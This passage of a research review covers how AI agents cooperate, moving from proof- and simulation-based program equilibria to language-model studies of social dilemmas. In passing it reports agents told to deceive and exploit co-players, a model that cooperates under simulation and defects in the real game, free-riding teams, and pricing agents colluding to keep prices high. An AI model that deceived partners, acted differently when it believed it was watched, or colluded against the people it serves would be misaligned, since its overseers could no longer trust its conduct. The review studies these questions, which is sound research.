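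CliqueBot is brittle, because one extra space in one program's code makes both programs defect. Two developers who implement the same idea in different programming languages also end up with mutual defection. A list of acceptable programs helps only with programs the developer already knows about. Readable code also doesn't remove the bad equilibria. If both players submit "always defect", neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain much the same range of outcomes as repeated play, including outcomes that favor one player.

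### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that decides whether to cooperate based on what its co-player will do, regardless of how the co-player's code is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the co-player will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no co-player can exploit FairBot.

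It's less obvious what two FairBots do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove, and so on. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that they cooperate. The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. For any statement X, if such a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", then it can prove X.

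Let X be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If X has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The proof system can prove this implication from FairBot's code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

This looks circular, but the theorem has an ordinary proof:

1. Write a statement L that means "if L has a proof, then X is true". Logicians have a standard method for making statements refer to themselves.
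2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can then also prove that L has a proof, and the two together give a proof of X.
3. So if L has a proof, X has one too. The system can already prove that if X has a proof, X is true. Therefore, if L has a proof, X is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is L itself, so L now has a proof, and X follows.

The system can carry out all of these steps itself, so it has proved X.

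Real programs can't search for proofs forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, under which FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since formalized the theory of such limited programs in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs.

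Intuition is a poor guide to how these programs behave. For example, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its co-player will defect ends up defecting against a copy of itself, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. If there is a proof that it defects against its copy, it will find that proof and defect, and by Löb's theorem this implies that it does defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, present a series of such surprises and argue that current game theory is ill-equipped to deal with them.

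FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the co-player would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what the program on the left earns.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
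| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Like agents trained by opponent shaping, PrudentBot exploits co-players that never retaliate. A developer who wants agents to be fair might well prefer FairBot.

### Cooperating on a simulation

Proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible. An agent could instead run its co-player's program to see which move it returns. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever returns a move.

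*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses a small random element to keep programs from simulating each other forever. With probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the co-player playing against it and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends the first time one of them cooperates without simulating, after 1/ε runs on average. Every program in the chain copies that cooperation, so both players always cooperate.

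How large can ε be? Suppose the co-player defects with probability d. The program then defects with probability (1 − ε)d. With the standard payoffs, the co-player's average is

3 + (3ε − 1)d − (1 − ε)d².

If ε is at most 1/3, the co-player's expected payoff is highest at d = 0, so it never gains by defecting. Above 1/3, it gains by defecting occasionally. Oesterheld likens the program to tit-for-tat, and the thresholds match, since 1 − ε corresponds to the continuation probability, which must be at least 2/3 for tit-for-tat to deter a single defection. A smaller ε protects better against defectors but takes more computing. At ε = 0.01, a constant defector earns only 1.04, but each decision takes about 100 runs. At ε = 1/3, the defector earns 2.33 and each decision takes three runs.

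The method doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so the number of simulations grows faster than the random stops can reduce it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes in advance how deep the simulations go, so they all stop together. Without shared random numbers, programs of this kind can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

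Unlike CliqueBots, these programs can cooperate without being identical. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a proof-based FairBot and a simulation-based FairBot cooperate with each other.

### Language models that write and read strategies

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of a co-player's program. How well this works depends on how accurately the models predict what a program will do.

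Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models whether each of 239 programs for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a constant cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. Newer models probably do better, but the test leaves out the hardest case, a program whose move depends on the reader's own code.

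In a second experiment, pairs of Kimi-K2 agents wrote Python programs to play for them. Each program received the other's code as input and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or Coins. The agents then saw the code and results and wrote new programs, ten times in all. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others were also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third group was told to deceive where it helped.

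Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, but they didn't substantially outscore their co-players. The honest agents lost a modest amount to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated selection among the three types. In Coins, the plain payoff maximisers became dominant, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma either the honest or the deceptive type could, depending on the starting mix.

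Reading code seems to have played a small part in this. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first of the ten matches and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents dropped the code-reading parts and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which need only the record of past moves. They could rely on ordinary repetition because each match lasted ten rounds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether language models could use readable code to cooperate in a single round.

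Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies reached cooperative equilibria only with opponent shaping.

### The argument from copies

An agent that can't read its co-player's code may still know that the two are alike. In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that rational players should cooperate even in a single round. Barasz and colleagues quote a later version of the argument by J. V. Howard, which compares the players to two good students who, given the same arithmetic problem, will necessarily get the same answer. If both players will make the same choice, they can only get 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so each should cooperate. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality.

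The argument doesn't need a perfect copy. Let m be the chance that the co-player's choice matches the agent's, whichever choice the agent makes. Cooperating then earns 3m on average, and defecting earns m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m. Cooperating is better when

m > (T − S)/(T − S + R − P) = 5/7,

or about 71%. At m = 0.9, cooperating earns 2.7 and defecting earns 1.4.

The condition "whichever choice the agent makes" is needed because two agents that almost always defect will have matched in nearly every past game, yet this is no evidence that one would cooperate if the other did. If an agent cooperates with one that always defects, their choices never match.

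This calculation treats the agent's own choice as evidence about its co-player, as evidential decision theory does. Causal decision theorists reply that an agent should count only what its choice causes, and its choice can't change the copy's move. If the copy cooperates with probability q, defecting earns the agent 1 + q more than cooperating, whatever q is. On this view, an agent that cooperates in order to have a cooperative copy makes the same mistake as someone who avoids the doctor because seeing one is evidence of being ill.

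Evidential decision theorists point out that pairs of copies that reason their way to cooperation get 3 each, while pairs that reason their way to defection get 1 each. Causal decision theorists answer that each cooperator could have had 5 by defecting, and that the cooperators did well because their partners cooperated, which they couldn't control.

Philosophers have disagreed about the same point in Newcomb's problem since 1969. The player can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Taking only the closed box is evidence that it contains $1 million, but taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) argues that the dispute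 often rests on loosely specified models and bare conviction. It quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who wrote that he was "convinced" the causal side was right, and proposes a shared mathematical framework for stating such problems.

The disagreement is sharper for software, because two copies of a deterministic program with the same input carry out the same calculation. It's therefore odd for one copy to treat its own answer as able to change while the other's stays the same. Under functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent chooses as if it were setting the result of that calculation wherever it runs. This gives a clear reason to cooperate with an exact copy, but it's less clear what it implies for two models that merely had similar training.

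A developer who chooses the program for both copies can avoid much of this dispute. That choice causes both moves, so even a causal decision theorist would choose a program that cooperates with its copy.

### Agents that see how alike they are

Usually two developers each choose one program. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), each developer submits a policy that receives a single number before it moves, a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ.

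In the simplest example, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, as usual, but T is only 4. Each developer picks a threshold for its agent. Each agent sees a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one developer lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that its agent sometimes defects, the gap becomes 0.1. Its agent then defects 20% of the time, but the other agent also defects 10% of the time, and the developer's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

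The developer's choice of policy changes what the co-player sees, so cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the developers, and no agent here has to treat its own choice as evidence. This result depends on the payoffs. With T = 5, the same change of threshold would raise the developer's average payoff to 3.08, and this set-up could sustain cooperation with a probability of at most 2/3.

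Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, agents that see only a single number for how different they are can sustain the same outcomes as agents with full access to each other's code. They also prove that in a class of symmetric games, under reasonable conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Repeated play and readable code do not rule out unequal payoffs in this way.

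One experiment tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate based on similarity, using a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means approximating a complicated function. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. The two networks took turns training to do as well as possible against each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended in mutual defection, because a network gains nothing by cooperating with a co-player that doesn't yet respond to similarity.

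Oesterheld and colleagues then pretrained each network to do well against both an exact copy of itself and random networks. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. When these networks trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, or about 56% of the possible gain. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but unlearned part of this when they trained against each other. Telling a copy from a random network is also easier than telling a cooperative rival from a well-trained selfish one.

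### What language models do with a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar their decision-making was to their co-player's, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The models played the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma from *CoopEval* (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0) and were instructed to maximise their own points. Without a similarity score, all but the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as Tewolde and colleagues had found for other recent models.

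Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. At 100%, it reasoned that defection was dominant and that both players would therefore defect, which is the answer causal decision theory gives. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% and never at higher scores.

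The models' written reasoning shows why they might switch at different points. At a score of 80%, Claude Haiku sometimes treated the score as the chance of a matching choice and compared 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, a method that favors cooperation above 75% with these payoffs. More often, models assumed that a co-player who didn't copy them would defect, which lowers the threshold to 50%. (With the standard payoffs, the two thresholds would be 5/7 and 1/3.) Raising the benefit of cooperating led the models that responded to similarity to cooperate at lower scores, as either calculation would predict. They mostly cited their own payoff and rarely the common good.

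Other studies also suggest that models respond to whether they expect another agent's choice to match theirs, not to whether it is a copy of them. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, found that seven leading models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices would match theirs as with a copy of themselves. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to favor evidential decision theory more.

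Models may not need a similarity score to cooperate. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that language-model agents that plan ahead settle into stable cooperation by inferring that their partner behaves as they do. Their theory builds on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which proves that an agent that prefers simple explanations will expect some similarity from the start, because a world in which two agents work alike is simpler to describe than one in which they work differently.

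But models are poor at judging how informative a similarity score is. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten tests, two of which were random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the test was random. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded scores from the random tests, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Wording also mattered. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents differed instead of their similarity, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference.

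The researchers then computed real scores for pairs drawn from five models and had each pair play. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the pairs recovered when the score was either the rate at which their answers agreed or the rating the models gave each other after reading each other's answers and reasoning.

| Source of the score | Rate of agreement | Models' own ratings |
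|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | 73% | 73% |
| **Personality questions** | 71% | 63% |
| **Newcomb-like problems** | 43% | 55% |
| **Very hard exam questions** | 2% | 62% |

The best of these figures are close to the 70% that mediation achieved in *CoopEval*. But the most relevant questions, about problems like Newcomb's, did worse than questions about personality. One of the five models, GPT-5.4 mini, defects at every score, so a partner that cooperated with it because of a high score would have earned nothing.

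### What each approach requires

Reading another agent's code is useful only if that code will make the decision. Someone has to guarantee this and ensure that the developer can't swap the program afterwards. A firm may also refuse to publish code that reveals its trade secrets or the highest price it would pay. Simulating the other agent doesn't require understanding its code, but it does require permission and computing power to run another firm's model. Simulation also fails if the model can tell it from the real game, since the model could then cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game.

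A similarity score reveals much less, but it has to reflect how the agents would decide in the game at hand. A developer could retrain a popular model to defect only in that game, and the result would match the original on almost any general test but exploit it every time they played. Even agents that share a model can differ if their users gave them different instructions. The score also has to come from someone both sides trust.

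Even partial information about each other can help agents cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs that receive only rough information about which program they face, such as its model family. The more information the programs had about each other, the more cooperation the equilibria could sustain, and the more often simulated selection led to cooperation. This is a reason to limit the information agents have about each other where people want them to compete or to check each other's work. If competing sellers' pricing agents all run on the same model, the agents may already have enough information about each other to keep prices high.

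## Tests with unfamiliar partners in richer environments

Most of the agents described so far chose between two moves and played against copies of themselves or a few known types of co-player. Deployed agents will meet strangers, often in groups, on tasks where no move is labeled as cooperative. There are already signs that cooperation may not carry over to these settings. Moral training on pairwise games didn't transfer to other tasks, and language models cooperated less when their partners changed every round.

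### Training a group, then adding strangers

Melting Pot is a set of tests for agents that learn by reinforcement. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built each test from an environment, such as the river-cleaning game Clean Up, and a set of ready-made co-players. It works like this:

1. A group of agents trains in the environment by any method the developer likes, but never meets the ready-made co-players.
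2. The tester stops the training and mixes the two groups. In "resident" tests the trained agents are the majority, and the question is whether a few outsiders can upset their cooperation. In "visitor" tests they are the minority and have to fit in with the others' habits.
3. In a further test, copies of one trained agent fill every place. A group with one cleaner and several apple pickers may do well, but a group of pickers alone would soon run out of apples.
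4. The score is the tested agents' average reward, usually on a scale where an agent that moves at random gets 0 and one trained directly on that test gets 1.

Some of the co-players react to what others do. For example, one in Clean Up cleans only if others are cleaning. Advantage Alignment's test in Commons Harvest followed the resident pattern.

Leibo and colleagues trained two versions of each of three learning algorithms, one on each agent's own reward and the other on the group's average reward. In a stag hunt, two of the algorithms scored about as well in training with either reward. With unfamiliar partners, their group-reward versions scored nearly as low as random play because defectors could exploit them. But in Clean Up, only agents trained on the group's reward did clearly better than random.

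The main score counts only the tested agents' rewards, so an agent that exploits generous strangers can score very well. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much the strangers earn and how equally they share it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) keeps this approach and expands the suite to more than 50 environments and 250 tests.

### Cooperating in plain language

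The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, applied the same idea to language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results. Agents describe in words what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. There were five kinds of scenario:

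- Friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Workers decide whether to strike, which raises everyone's wages only if enough of them join in.
- Contestants on a reality show talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Twenty-five teams entered agents that all ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote the code around the model, such as its memory and the questions used to prompt it. The final tests used new versions of the scenarios and unfamiliar co-players. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior.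 The best entries differed most from the baseline in persuasion.

The five highest-rated entries and the baseline then played each other. The entry that had previously ranked fourth won. The one that had ranked first now had the lowest rating of the six under Elo, the system used in chess, although other ranking methods put it fourth. As in Axelrod's tournaments, an agent's rank depended on which other agents it played with.

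Smith and colleagues warn that some teams had tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios, and that the model sometimes produced irrelevant text. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how today's much stronger models would perform.

### Sharing a resource that can collapse

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a lake, pasture or river. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the stock collapses.

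Five agents can take 10 tons each every month without reducing the stock, which earns each of them 120 tons in a year. Most of the 2024 models earned about 20 each because they emptied the lake in the first month. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four established agents, the number of sustained runs fell to 5 of 15, and average earnings fell from 66 to about 35.

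Those models are long out of date. Researchers still use the game, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), but the clearest evidence on recent models comes from a different test. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five copies of a model play versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest whose rules the agents had to discover. In the cleaning game, an agent must pick up two tools in the right order to treat a given kind of waste, and only 7 of the 16 possible pairs have any effect. In the harvesting game, an apple's color and ripeness determine how many points it gives and how fast it regrows. The rules and map change between episodes but stay the same for the five trials within each one, so only the co-players' behavior changes during an episode. Agents keep notes from one trial to the next, can't talk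 to each other, and score only for the apples they eat themselves.

In the first two trials of the cleaning game, agents learned most of the tool pairs they would ever know. After that, fewer and fewer of them cleaned. This could be a sensible division of labor, so Guo and colleagues also measured the total waste each team cleared. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept their cleaning and earnings high. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks more like free riding.

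A team's average earnings can hide how unevenly its members share the work. After the second trial, one GPT-6 Luna agent noted that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. A teammate had cleared 49 cells of waste and eaten none.

No team kept the orchard alive for a whole trial of the harvesting game. Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept it alive longest, and one of them noted after the first trial that nobody should take the last three apples of a patch. From the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that restraint wasn't worthwhile because the others would strip the patches anyway. The prompts didn't mention that the others were copies of the same model.

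Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In the cleaning game, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In the harvesting game, Claude stopped limiting its harvest, and the orchard died as quickly as it had with the other models' single-model teams.

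Claude may have behaved differently in the two games because the incentives differ. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In the cleaning game, a lone cooperator earned more than agents did when nobody cooperated, since apples grow only if someone cleans. In the harvesting game, agents always earned more by defecting. Cleaning while four others free ride can therefore serve an agent's own interest as well as the group's.

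The results come from only three episodes per model in each game. The ban on talking may also have hurt cooperation, since communication reduced overuse by 21% in GovSim.

### Cooperation out of habit

An agent can also cooperate without paying attention to what cooperation achieves. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, they all lose it with probability p.

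If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and by just reaching the target when p is above it. At p = 0.1, for example, contributing nothing leaves each player with 36 on average.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, most of them small or inexpensive. The table shows the average contribution per player when all six players were copies of the same model. For the last three columns, they also told each player in the prompt that only its own final payoff mattered.

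| | No risk | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Contributing then protects nobody, so neither caution nor concern for others can explain it. The models seem to have paid their share by default once the prompt mentioned a target. When the prompt stated the goal, most of them stopped doing this at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying a full share at high risk.

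The models did adapt to their partners, so the study's title overstates the case a little. In games with programs that always gave the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. But the models didn't adapt very well. Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the group had reached its target or was certain to miss it.

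A strategy that works among copies of the same model can fail when a different model joins the group. Groups of Gemini agents always reached the target, with each agent contributing exactly 2 per round. With one Qwen agent in the group, they succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and left the pool just short. Groups of Claude Haiku agents contributed slightly more than necessary, which could make up for the missing contribution.

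The mix of players also affected which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a simulated population of six, copying favored Qwen, because whoever pays least always earns most within a group. At 90% risk, groups in that simulation reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk by paying exactly its fair share.

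### The right average from the wrong behavior

Researchers sometimes use language models in place of people, which would be a cheap way to test how an agent treats human strangers. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) compared nine open models with the people in an earlier experiment. Each player in a network chose one move per round to play with all their neighbors. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. This dilemma is slightly weaker than usual because defecting against a defector earns no more than cooperating.

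The nine models behaved very differently from one another. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, for most of their analysis, so some resemblance to people was guaranteed. On a grid of 625 players with four neighbors each, the model's cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as people's had. The model cooperated 29% of the time on average, compared with 37% for people.

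Cooperation rates varied much more among people than among the model's agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points. On a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbors, players who cooperated at random at the average human rate would have matched the spread among people better than the model did.

The model also differed from people in how its agents responded to their neighbors. On the grid, after an agent had defected, the relationship between its neighbors' cooperation and its own next move was the opposite of that seen in people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players made some results closer to the human ones but didn't correct this difference.

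Because of these differences, an agent could do well in tests with simulated people and badly with real ones. Its best move depends on how its co-players will react, and two populations with the same average behavior can react in opposite ways.

### Unwilling or unable?

An agent may overfish because it is greedy or because it hasn't worked out how many fish it can safely take. These problems have different remedies, so a good test has to distinguish between them.

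One way to help agents cooperate is to give them the knowledge they lack. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the GovSim prompt about what would happen if everyone took too much, and groups then lasted significantly longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the sentence as including the exact amount above which the stock would shrink. The improvement suggests that many agents had been willing to conserve the resource but bad at the calculation. However, asking what would happen if everyone did the same is also a moral argument, which may have made agents more willing to conserve.

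Researchers can also test an agent's knowledge separately from its behavior. Huynh and colleagues asked their models whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk, but contributed almost the same amount in both cases. In OpenSocialJax's harvesting game, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each learned 76% of the apple values, but Claude Opus picked 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage and DeepSeek only 37%. An agent that picks an apple too early loses points itself, so DeepSeek's result reflects poor play rather than selfishness.

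A developer can test willingness more directly by changing the agent's goal while keeping the task the same. Teams of GPT-6 Luna agents told to care about the group earned more than teams told to care only about themselves, so the model could do better when it had a reason to. A developer could also test one agent alone in the orchard. If it conserves the apples when alone but strips the trees when others are present, it can manage the orchard, and the problem is how it deals with the others.
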